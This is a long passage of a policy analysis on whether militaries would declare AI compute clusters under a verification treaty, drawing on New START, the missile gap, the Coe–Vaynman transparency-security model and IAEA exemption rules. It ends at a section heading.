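When the Senate debated New START in 2010, General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, warned that without the treaty the United States would rapidly lose sight of what Russia was building. Planners would have to rely on worst-case assumptions, hedging against surprises would cost more, and the United States would have to concentrate scarce intelligence assets on Russia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Consequences of Failure of New START to Enter into Force* (2010) quotes his statement.

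The intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want the data. They told Congress that without a treaty they would need to point more satellites at Russia, leaving fewer to watch Iraq and Afghanistan for the military, according to a Washington Times report summarised in Ploughshares' *New START's Importance for the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2010). James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, judged that "from an intelligence perspective only" the country was better off with the treaty, in remarks that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation collected. An agency asked to declare its own clusters might reason the same way, since it would be one of the main readers of the rival's declaration.

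These officials served an administration that wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so their support is unsurprising. But General John Hyten, who held Chilton's post during Donald Trump's first term, similarly told the Washington Examiner, in *America's nuclear commander defends deterrence*, that the treaty gave him a known limit to plan against and insight into exactly what Russia was doing.

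Admiral Charles Richard, Hyten's successor, saw less value in verification. He agreed at a hearing in February 2026 that it reduces the uncertainty in intelligence estimates, but he called this benefit "very minor" compared with the weapons that no treaty limited, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026). China had signed no such treaty, and Russia had built weapons that New START did not cover. At the same hearing, Timothy Morrison, a former Trump official, cited an estimate that the treaty restricted 92% of the American arsenal but only 45% of Russia's.

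Richard's complaint also applies to chips. The usefulness of a declaration depends on how it defines what must be declared. A ministry that declares all its clusters gains little if its rival does most of its military computing on rented commercial machines and the register does not record who uses them.

### After Russia stopped reporting

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its data update the next month and stopped sending notifications in June. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them.

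The loss was smaller than Chilton had predicted, at least at first. Nearly two years later, the State Department was still highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads at its last update, and the department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it for parts of 2024. The department could not certify that Russia was complying, though it found that the violations did not threaten American security.

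Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, suggested an innocent explanation for the apparent excess. When Russia takes a submarine out of service for long maintenance, the warheads on its missiles no longer count. Under the treaty, Russia would have reported the change to the United States, but now American analysts might still be counting those warheads. Similarly, if a ministry replaces 10,000 old chips without saying so, a rival that sees the new ones arrive may add them to the old total.

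New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year without verification, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no negotiations on limits had begun.

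The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that distrust and worst-case thinking will fill the gap. An American statement quoted in The Cipher Brief's *After New START* did list expanding US nuclear forces among the steps the treaty's expiry made possible. That is weak evidence for the value of information, because the United States had other reasons to consider expanding. China's arsenal was growing, and Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, complained at the Hudson Institute that the treaty had left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and its new intercontinental systems.

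American analysts also had twelve years of Russian data when the reports stopped, and missile forces change slowly. Nobody has a comparable record of military AI clusters. If a ministry's stock of chips doubles every eight months, a two-year-old count will be too low by a factor of eight. A computing register would therefore go out of date sooner than New START's database did, and an interruption would affect a state that relied on it within a few quarters.

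### The missile gap

The worst-case planning that Chilton warned about had a famous precedent. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American agencies could not count such rockets. Their U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when flights over it ended in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down one of the planes.

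Analysts instead estimated what Soviet factories could produce, and the press and Democratic politicians soon spoke of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

| US intelligence estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961, after better satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
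| Actual force in 1961 | About 4 operational launchers |

By then the United States was well ahead. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he sped up American missile programs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

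Lyndon Johnson made a similar argument that January in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. In the letter, which Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*, Johnson warned that a race in missile defenses and the weapons to defeat them would bring both sides "colossal costs" and little extra security. The letter helped start the talks that led to the first limits on strategic weapons.

Ignorance explains only part of the American build-up. Kennedy's officials knew by late 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States, and they kept building. The Air Force wanted missiles, Congress was willing to pay for them, and planners had to consider what the Soviet Union might build next. McNamara also had an interest in blaming bad intelligence for decisions he had made himself. Still, fear of a Soviet lead influenced policy in the years when the United States committed itself to these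 programs.

Secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and since nobody could check, the boasts won him some attention but also led the United States to build a much larger arsenal. A truthful declaration might have slowed the Americans down, but it would also have revealed that the Soviet Union had almost nothing able to reach their cities, which Khrushchev most wanted to hide. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly announced that the United States was ahead. Some historians think this exposure helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

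The missile gap therefore shows more clearly that the uninformed side wastes money than that the weaker side should confess.

### How wrong a state could be about computing

The high end of the June 1961 estimate was about 25 times the real number. If a rival made the same error about a ministry with 20,000 H100-equivalents, it would think the ministry had 500,000. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the rival would spend about $15 billion to match 480,000 chips that did not exist, not counting buildings or power.

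An error that large is unlikely for a big site whose power supply is visible, but how much computing that power supports depends on the chips. A 100-megawatt site filled with NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, would hold roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents after allowing for the power used by cooling and other equipment. The same site filled with the B200, announced in 2024, would hold about 110,000. An analyst who knows the site's power but not its chips could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.

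That happens to match the rule that Richard gave his intelligence staff. He told senators that the rule was to double or triple any number the staff received for China, and that it had held up since he retired. A planner who tripled an accurate estimate of 20,000 chips would prepare for 60,000. Matching the extra 40,000 would cost about $1.25 billion, and a declaration would save most of that money if the planner believed it.

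The largest uncertainty may be about who uses the chips. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and its armed forces use somewhere between 1% and 20% of them. A rival would have to plan for a military total of anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000, a range almost as wide as the missile gap. Declarations that named the owner or user of each cluster would narrow that range.

A serious objection to counting this as a saving is that a government could order a commercial cloud company to run military work within days, whereas missiles have no civilian version. A cautious planner might therefore treat all million chips as potentially military, whatever the defense ministry declared. The declaration would then help the planner forecast what the rival's armed forces do in an ordinary year, but would help much less in preparing for the worst case.

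Better information could also lead a state to buy more. If American analysts in 1961 had discovered 500 Soviet missiles, Congress would have paid for a faster build-up. Gottemoeller claimed only that uncertainty may lead the United States to spend more than it has to on nuclear weapons. That claim is reasonable for computing too if planners tend to overestimate their rivals' capacity. If they have been underestimating it, a register would lead the ministry to request a larger budget, but the ministry would at least be preparing for the capacity its rival actually had.

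### Announcing a machine that does secret work

Some governments publicize computers whose work is secret. The two American examples and one French example below show how much an owner can publish about a computer without revealing the work it does.

| | El Capitan | French defense ministry's AI supercomputer | Utah Data Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US nuclear weapons agency | The ministry's AI agency | US National Security Agency |
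| Site | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | Fort Mont-Valérien, near Paris | Bluffdale, Utah |
| Published about its size | About 44,500 AMD MI300A chips, tested speed, power use of about 30 megawatts | A claim to be Europe's most powerful classified machine for AI | Power supply of about 65 megawatts, cost of over $1 billion |
| Published about its use | Simulating nuclear weapons | Training AI on secret military data | Storing and processing intelligence |
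| Withheld | Weapons codes, test data, results | Training data, resulting models | Chip types and numbers, programs, data |

The entry for El Capitan contains nearly everything the MIRI draft's register would require, apart from serial numbers. Each of the machine's chips has about the same peak speed as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so anyone can calculate that it is equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s. Scientists used it for open research, including a tsunami model, before the laboratory moved it to a secret network. The French ministry cited a rank, which sounds impressive but is hard to check because the owners of other classified machines do not publish their speeds.

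Publicizing El Capitan plausibly serves a military purpose. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and Morrison warned senators that by 2035 its warheads will on average be 30 years past their design lives. A foreign planner might wonder whether they still work. The United States addresses that doubt partly with powerful simulations, and Senator Jack Reed cited the laboratories' annual assurances that they have no technical need to test. El Capitan can help convince other governments that the warheads work only if those governments know about it. However, there is no public evidence that Russia or China doubted the warheads before El Capitan or worried more about them afterwards.

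Allies are a more likely audience. Richard recalled that in his conversations with them "the issue was less about treaties" and more about American capability and will. A large military cluster could reassure a partner that depends on the United States for intelligence or missile warning. France can present its machine to European governments and defense companies as an alternative to American clouds for their most sensitive data, although the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped build it. The ministry may also recruit engineers more easily if they know what hardware they will use.

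These cases are a biased sample, because governments choose which machines to show. El Capitan is the fastest supercomputer in the United States, and the French machine was a political symbol of independence. Neither government has published a full list of its military clusters. The cases show that an owner can reveal a machine's size while keeping its work secret, but not that a ministry would benefit from also declaring its small, outdated and secret machines.

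### Whether the trailing state wants to look

A state that is behind in AI seems to have the most to gain from an exchange of declarations. It would learn how far behind it is and whether the leader is about to pull further ahead, and it has fewer advanced secrets to lose. Daley thinks a trailing state may welcome warning of the leader's training runs for similar reasons.

The nuclear record mostly suggests the opposite. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of their military sites and let each other's planes photograph them. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer nuclear weapons, refused. It agreed to exchange data on long-range forces only in the SALT II treaty of 1979, when it had reached rough equality. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and it still insists that the other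 two cut their arsenals before it accepts limits, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Reed told the Senate hearing he presumed that China would not negotiate seriously before it reached parity.

Part of this reluctance is specific to nuclear weapons. A state with only a few missiles has an unusually good reason to hide them, because some must survive a surprise attack for them to deter anyone. A cluster used for logistics or intelligence does not have to survive an attack for deterrence to work. China also objects to limits on its arsenal, but a register of chips need not limit anything. In unofficial talks, Gottemoeller found Chinese participants interested in discussing nuclear risks, and she thought missile launch notifications and better hotlines could be a way to begin. A trailing state might agree to give similar notice of very large training runs long before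 it accepted a list of its military clusters.

Eisenhower's proposal also suggests that being behind in weapons matters less than being behind in information. The United States led in nuclear weapons, but it had far more to learn from an exchange because Soviet society was closed, while Soviet officials could find a good deal of what they wanted in American newspapers.

The same imbalance exists in computing. American companies announce their largest data centers, and local governments publish planning documents. China's largest supercomputers mostly disappeared from the TOP500 for several years, and much of its military computing is hard to see from outside. If both countries filled in a register, the United States would probably learn more about China's big clusters than China would about America's. Most of the American entries that were new to China would belong to intelligence agencies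 and secret programs, so the agencies that disclosed the most might not be the ones that benefited.

A leader can also use a rival's declaration to avoid buying chips it doesn't need. Suppose the leader has 100,000 H100-equivalents and wants at least one and a half times its rival's capacity. If it believes the rival has between 20,000 and 90,000, it needs 135,000 to be safe, so it orders another 35,000 at a cost of about $1.1 billion. If the rival then declared 40,000, the leader would know it already had more than enough and could cancel the order. It would go ahead with the order if the rival declared 90,000.

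This reasoning applies to a leading government that wants a comfortable margin, but not to one that expects its lead to become permanent and decisive, because the latter would keep buying chips however many its rival declared.

### What a state can get without a treaty

A ministry can impress allies, attract engineers or show off a fast machine without a rival's agreement. It can choose which cluster to announce and when, and say nothing about the rest. These benefits are a reason for selective publicity, and an official who opposes a register can still get all of them.

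A country that declares its AI cluster unilaterally does not oblige others to declare theirs. In May 2010 the United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads. The following year Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in a speech that Reif and Estanislau quote that other countries needed to be as open. Russia and China have still not published comparable totals.

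A state usually needs a reciprocal agreement to learn what a rival has. The parties have to settle what counts as a cluster, how often to report and what happens when one of them stops. New START also banned each side from obstructing the other's satellites and other national technical means, which helped American analysts even between inspections. A narrow agreement can last. When the United States stopped sending New START notifications in 2023, it continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, because neither side wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack.

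Reassurance falls between the two groups. A ministry with a small cluster might want to publish its size so that a nervous neighbour does not build a larger cluster in response. It can do this alone, but the neighbour has little reason to believe a low figure from a government that would benefit from understating it. Richard opposed extending New START's limits for a year without verification, and a planner who triples the estimates of his own intelligence agencies is unlikely to accept a rival's unverified figure. Inspection may therefore reassure neighbours more than the announcement does.

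## The case for limited declaration

A ministry that rejects a full register might still accept a declaration that reveals enough to reassure its rivals but too little to endanger its own forces. Governments have sometimes found this balance in arms control, but they have failed more often. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a model to explain why.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the rarity of arms control to a transparency-security trade-off, in which the information that proves a state's compliance can also help its adversary in a conflict. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to do less of it. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom agree, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. A workable agreement must make detection likely enough to deter cheating (the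 transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the observer would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

### The players and their choices

The model has two states that bargain over a set of disputed issues. State A, the observer, worries that state B, the builder, will arm. In each period they make these choices:

1. The observer either takes costly action against the builder, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed issues.
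2. The builder opens itself to monitoring or stays closed.
3. The builder accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection leads to conflict.
4. If it accepts, the builder decides in secret whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may succeed or fail, and a success becomes public at once.
5. If the attempt fails, the observer may still detect it. Detection is more likely if the builder is open to monitoring.

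The costly action can be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or a matching build-up, so the model also covers a rival that uses a chip register to decide which suppliers to cut off.

Without an agreement, the builder arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, since everyone expects it to arm. A ministry that refuses inspectors may therefore have nothing forbidden to hide.

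### A deal without monitoring

Under a deal, the builder promises not to arm, and the observer rewards it with a better share of the disputed issues. If the observer relies only on its own satellites and spies, a deal is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

The right side is the builder's temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the observer can make the builder expect to lose by cheating. The values in this table are made up.

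| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.2 |
| τ_c | Chance that the observer detects a failed attempt when the builder is closed | To be found |
| W_n^B | What the builder can expect from a conflict once it is newly armed | 15 |
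| V_p^A, V_p^B | What the observer and the builder can expect if the deal collapses | 11 and 5 |
| S | Surplus that the deal preserves | 4 |

The disputed issues are worth one unit per period, or 20 in total when each period counts for 5% less than the one before (1 ÷ (1 − 0.95)). If the deal collapses, the two states fight, and the observer can expect 11 and the builder 5. The conflict destroys the remaining 4, which is the surplus S. The observer prefers to fight because peace would be worth only 18.6 in total after the cost of the builder's arming, and the builder could expect at least 8.4 of that, leaving the observer with at most 10.2.

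The builder's temptation to cheat is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × (15 − 5) = 0.75. Its expected loss from cheating is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ_c) × 4, or 0.38 + 3.42τ_c, where τ_c is the detection rate per period. The loss equals the temptation when the detection rate is about 11%. At 5%, the expected loss is only 0.55, so the builder cheats and no deal is possible. At 20%, the expected loss is 1.06, which is enough to deter cheating.

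With an 11% detection rate, a builder that kept trying would face about an even chance of being caught before it succeeded. The required rate rises quickly with the builder's speed. If the chance of success doubled to 20% per period, the observer would need to detect 31% of failed attempts.

### A deal with monitoring

Suppose the observer's own intelligence detects only 5% of attempts to arm, and monitoring would raise this to 20%. If the monitoring revealed nothing except whether the builder was arming, a deal would now be possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that under this condition some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however much the builder would gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, a builder that cheated would do no better than with no deal, because the observer would notice at once and respond as it would have without one.

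In practice, inspectors and declarations also reveal other things. Let W_o^A and W_o^B be what the observer and the builder can expect from a conflict that begins while the builder is open. Openness may raise the first and lower the second. A deal with monitoring has to satisfy two conditions:

δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The first condition is the same as before but uses τ_o, the higher detection rate under monitoring. If openness makes the observer better off in a conflict than it would be without a deal, V_p^A and V_p^B become W_o^A and W_o^B, and the surplus S shrinks. In the second condition, V_c^B is what the builder can expect without a deal, which is 5 in the example. This condition ensures that the benefits of the deal are large enough to give each side the least it will accept, which is what the observer could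 win by attacking an open builder and what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm.

With the numbers above, the second condition becomes 6.5 + 0.95 × W_o^A ≤ 20, so the observer's war value cannot exceed about 14.2. The next table assumes that the builder loses half a point for each point the observer gains from monitoring.

| Observer's war value | Builder's war value | Detection rate needed |
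|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 11% |
| 12 | 4.5 | 16% |
| 13 | 4 | 22% |
| 14 | 3.5 | 31% |
| 14.5 | 3.25 | No rate is high enough |

Monitoring that detected 20% of attempts would support a deal in the first two rows but not in the third. In the last row, even perfect detection would not support a deal, because the observer could not credibly promise to leave the builder alone. This gives ministries a reason to limit what they declare. If a report helped a rival in a conflict without making cheating easier to catch, removing it would make the agreement more stable.

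Each side in a chip agreement would both build and observe. When the appendix extends the model to this case, the surplus must outweigh both sides' temptations combined. If each side faced the temptation in the example and the surplus were still 4, each would have to detect about 33% of the other's attempts, three times as many as before. There is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either side.

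### Undeclared clusters as a form of arming

To apply the model to computing, we can treat building an undeclared cluster as arming and the 90 days between register updates as one period. With a 10% chance of success per period, a hidden cluster takes two and a half years to complete on average, which is plausible for a large data center. A detection rate of 11% per period gives the rival about a 37% chance of noticing the cluster within a year.

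The comparison is loose. In the model, a state that has armed successfully shows its new weapons to get a better bargain, and the deal ends. A secret cluster may be worth most while it stays secret, so a state that cheats could keep both the cluster and the benefits of the agreement. Its rival would therefore need a higher detection rate than in the model to deter cheating.

The model also assumes that the observer never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would not change their results much. But a rival watching for hidden clusters might raise many, because a new commercial data center looks much like a military one.

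A register need not limit how many chips a state owns. Without such a limit, a ministry can build a cluster legally and violates the agreement only if it fails to declare it. The model fits better when the agreement also restricts training, as the MIRI draft does, because a state could then use a hidden cluster for training that the agreement forbids.

The value of 15 for an armed builder also implies a large shift in power. A few thousand hidden chips might shift it much less. If the value were 9, the observer would tolerate the buildup rather than fight over it, and a detection rate of about 4% would be enough for a deal. Governments that disagree about the military value of AI will therefore disagree about how much monitoring they need, even if they agree about everything else.

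### Warships, armies and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three rivalries. One is the dispute over Iraq's weapons, in which Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly to protect himself from a coup. The other two produced both successes and failures, so they are more useful for comparing different kinds of limits.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 did not provide for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and naval staffs expected to hear about a new one from spies or newspapers. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. It knew it might miss a small excess in tonnage but would not miss a large one.

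Limits on armies and aircraft would have been much harder to check from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army in weeks, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could police such limits, as the Allies had shown in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to let any in. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that if France saw how low they were, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that inspections would show Japan how the Philippines were defended.

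A 1951 CIA estimate noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union made a similar point at the United Nations in 1959, but it did not oppose inspections on principle. That same year it accepted them in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The United States asked for inspections of weapons plants, and the Soviet Union refused. Privately, American officials decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspections. By then each side could reliably count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, so the negotiators limited those rather than the missiles themselves.

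Satellites could not track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The final treaty limited permanent monitoring to one production plant in each country. A sensor at the gate of the Soviet plant identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. The head of the General Staff objected to inspections of conventional forces in Europe, warning that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they considered this more embarrassing than threatening.

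The evidence supports the theory fairly well but leaves room for other explanations. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections only because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse, so public positions are weak evidence of real fears. The internal documents are more convincing. It is also hard to judge how severe a trade-off was without knowing whether a deal followed. The INF trade-off became milder partly because procedures improved and partly because Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted an agreement, and a government that wants an agreement may persuade itself that the risks are acceptable.

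*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes SALT I partly to satellites but more to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for military missiles and spacecraft. By the 1970s it kept its missiles in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers, so American analysts could tell them apart.

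The largest data centers are the closest computing equivalent to battleships. They take a long time to build, use as much power as a town, and are visible from space. Two governments might agree to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents with little or no inspection. A few racks in a ministry basement are more like interwar conscripts or airliners, because a rival could not count the racks without sending someone inside.

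### Whether AI is too widely used to control

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that limits on military AI can work at all. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily a rival can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used fall into what they call a "dead zone", where rivals would struggle to detect military uses without inspectors, but inspectors would see too much.

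Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space systems have all fallen into this zone at some point. The only agreement on any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the United States feared they would expose its most sensitive satellites.

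Vaynman and Volpe expect the same outcome for AI. A military model may look like a civilian one until someone examines its inner workings, and that examination could reveal secrets about many other systems. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a step of this kind in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

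Vaynman and Volpe's prediction applies less well to a count of chips. A register that covers every cluster in a country avoids half of the problem, because it doesn't have to distinguish military clusters from civilian ones. They also left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. But their other point still holds. A ministry may use one cluster for logistics, intelligence and targeting, and anyone who inspects the cluster's workloads could learn about all three.

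In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues share Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI in mobile weapons but are more optimistic about data centers. They think states could verify rules on computing there after a few years of serious work, even if armed forces and intelligence agencies use the chips for secret purposes. Such verification would depend on monitoring equipment that nobody has yet installed on a large scale, so a ministry deciding today would be choosing among simpler ways to limit its declaration.

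### Telling only the treaty partners

The simplest way to limit a declaration is to restrict who sees it. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on 31 July 1991, they also signed a separate agreement to exchange the geographic coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic forces. The treaty let each side publish most of the initial data on its weapons, but neither could release the coordinates or diagrams unless both agreed.

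Declaring clusters only to a partner state makes it easier to keep the details from terrorists, journalists and other states, without making it harder for the partner to detect cheating. It gives no protection against the partner, which is usually the country the ministry fears most. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept that partly because each had already photographed the other's missile silos. As Harack and colleagues point out, disclosing only what a rival's intelligence agencies already know involves no trade-off. That argument applies to the largest data centers but not to a hidden cluster at an intelligence agency.

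Keeping the register secret also shuts out people who might notice a false entry. Independent analysts regularly find new military sites in commercial satellite images, but they cannot point out that a site is missing from a register they have never seen. If two large powers both preferred to ignore a violation, nobody else could challenge them.

A state could go further and report only to an international body, which would tell the other parties only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that in principle this would remove the trade-off entirely. In practice the parties would have to trust the body to report violations and to keep out spies. The MIRI draft instead requires its technical body to pass everything to the United States and China unfiltered. An amendment that let the body withhold the addresses of sensitive sites would make the draft easier for ministries to accept,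 but each government would then depend on the body's inspectors to catch the other's cheating.

### Totals instead of sites

A ministry could declare only a national total, say 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would give a rival no list of targets. States already do something similar with civilian plutonium. Under guidelines adopted in 1997, nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to publish their national holdings every year. The guidelines don't provide for inspections, and China stopped reporting after its report for 2016.

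Declaring only a total protects security better than listing sites does, but it is much less transparent. If a register lists sites, finding a single unlisted cluster proves a violation. If it gives only a total, the ministry can say that any cluster a rival discovers was already in the count. A rival that found 3,000 chips at an air base would learn almost nothing about whether the declared total of 20,000 was true. To prove a violation, it would have to find more than 20,000 chips, all in military use.

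As a compromise, a ministry could list its large sites, which a rival can see anyway, and give one total for the rest. The loophole would then cover only the small clusters, but the ministry could still hide a large program by dividing it among many of them. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, the total for small clusters matters as much as the list of large ones.

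Harack and colleagues also propose special hardware that would monitor chips closely while making it impossible to locate them accurately. A rival could then check that declared chips were following the rules without knowing where to aim a missile. The hardware would not help the rival find undeclared chips.

### Reporting late

Delayed reporting protects information that loses its value with time. States that take part in the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms report each year the weapons they imported and exported in the previous calendar year, so the reports seldom reveal a delivery still under way. A ministry could report its clusters the same way, perhaps with a delay of six or twelve months.

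The delay would help most when the ministry moved chips during a crisis, when advance notice could look like preparation for war. If the ministry reported a transfer six months afterwards, the rival could still trace the chips but could not learn the ministry's plans from the report.

Delay does much more harm when reporting a cluster's size, because counts of a fast-growing stock soon go out of date. It also gives a cheat time to finish building. If a builder had a 10% chance of completing a hidden cluster in each 90-day period, it would have about a 34% chance of completing one before the first late report was due. It could even train a forbidden model and dismantle the cluster before then, since a large cluster needs only days for such a run. It is therefore sensible to report new clusters promptly and movements between known sites late.

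### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

A ministry could also declare a cluster in full but limit inspections of it. Past treaties often limited inspections by place or time, and Vaynman and Volpe give several examples. After the Korean War, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. Under the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, they could count them only in certain zones. The INF inspections ended after a set period. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice because Iran might have refused a deal that helped the United States pick targets, and because imperfect monitoring can be enough to deter cheating.

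The MIRI draft would let inspectors treat clusters differently depending on how sensitive they are. One version of its Article VII lists methods that reveal little about the work, such as measuring a site's power use, heat and network traffic. It would also let the inspecting body restrict the connections between chips, so that a cluster could run finished models but not train large ones. A codebreaking agency might accept slow connections more readily than a foreign inspector reading its workloads. But if no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off, and few agencies would agree to that for a system they use every day.

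Lighter checks at sensitive sites ease the security requirement where secrets are most concentrated, but a government that planned to cheat would do so at those sites. Suppose inspectors would detect 20% of violations at ordinary sites and 5% at sensitive ones. The average across all sites might well exceed the 11% required for a deal in the example above, but the deal would still fail because the cheating would happen where the detection rate is 5%. Governments would also be tempted to label ordinary clusters as sensitive.

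An agreement could reduce this problem by capping the capacity each state may hold at sensitive sites. Governments could also keep their AI clusters away from other secrets, which Harack and colleagues list as a best practice for verification. Nuclear inspections work partly because of this kind of separation. Vaynman and Volpe found that West Germany, when negotiating over inspections in 1967, worried about industrial espionage in its nuclear industry but not about its other military secrets, because its reactors were separate from its armed forces. A ministry could admit inspectors at less risk if its largest AI cluster were in a separate building rather than in the basement of its headquarters.

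### Taking chips out of inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a rule for military uses that are secret but legal. Countries without nuclear weapons must let the agency account for all their peaceful nuclear material, but Paragraph 14 of its standard agreement allows them to withdraw material from inspection for permitted military uses such as submarine reactors.

The country must tell the agency what the activity is and confirm that the material will not go into nuclear weapons and that the country has not promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The country and the agency then agree on how long, or in what circumstances, inspections will stop. The country must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but the agency has no right to approve the military activity or to receive classified information about it. Inspections resume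 when the material returns to peaceful use. No country had used the paragraph when Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, began discussing an arrangement with the agency.

A chip agreement could copy this rule. A navy would report how many chips it had withdrawn for use at sea, and inspectors would check them again when the ship retired them. This would satisfy the security requirement almost completely, because the rival would learn the quantity and general purpose of the chips but not their location or workload. It would also solve much of the problem that warships and mobile headquarters cannot give notice each time they move.

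The exemption creates a loophole because nobody can check the material while it is exempt. Submarine fuel may contain uranium suitable for bombs, and a country could claim to need the uranium for a reactor and then divert it. Chips are easier to misuse. Removing fuel from a sealed reactor is slow and difficult, but an operator can switch a cluster from weather forecasting to forbidden training in minutes and switch it back before an inspection. An exempt cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents running at 50% utilisation would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

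Size limits would help. A ship with three eight-chip servers would need more than two and a half years to reach the same total, so exempting it would carry little risk. But a navy with a hundred such ships would have 2,400 exempt chips, which it could bring ashore and connect. An agreement would therefore have to cap the national total of exempt chips as well as the number on each ship.

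## Whether a declared cluster is easier to attack

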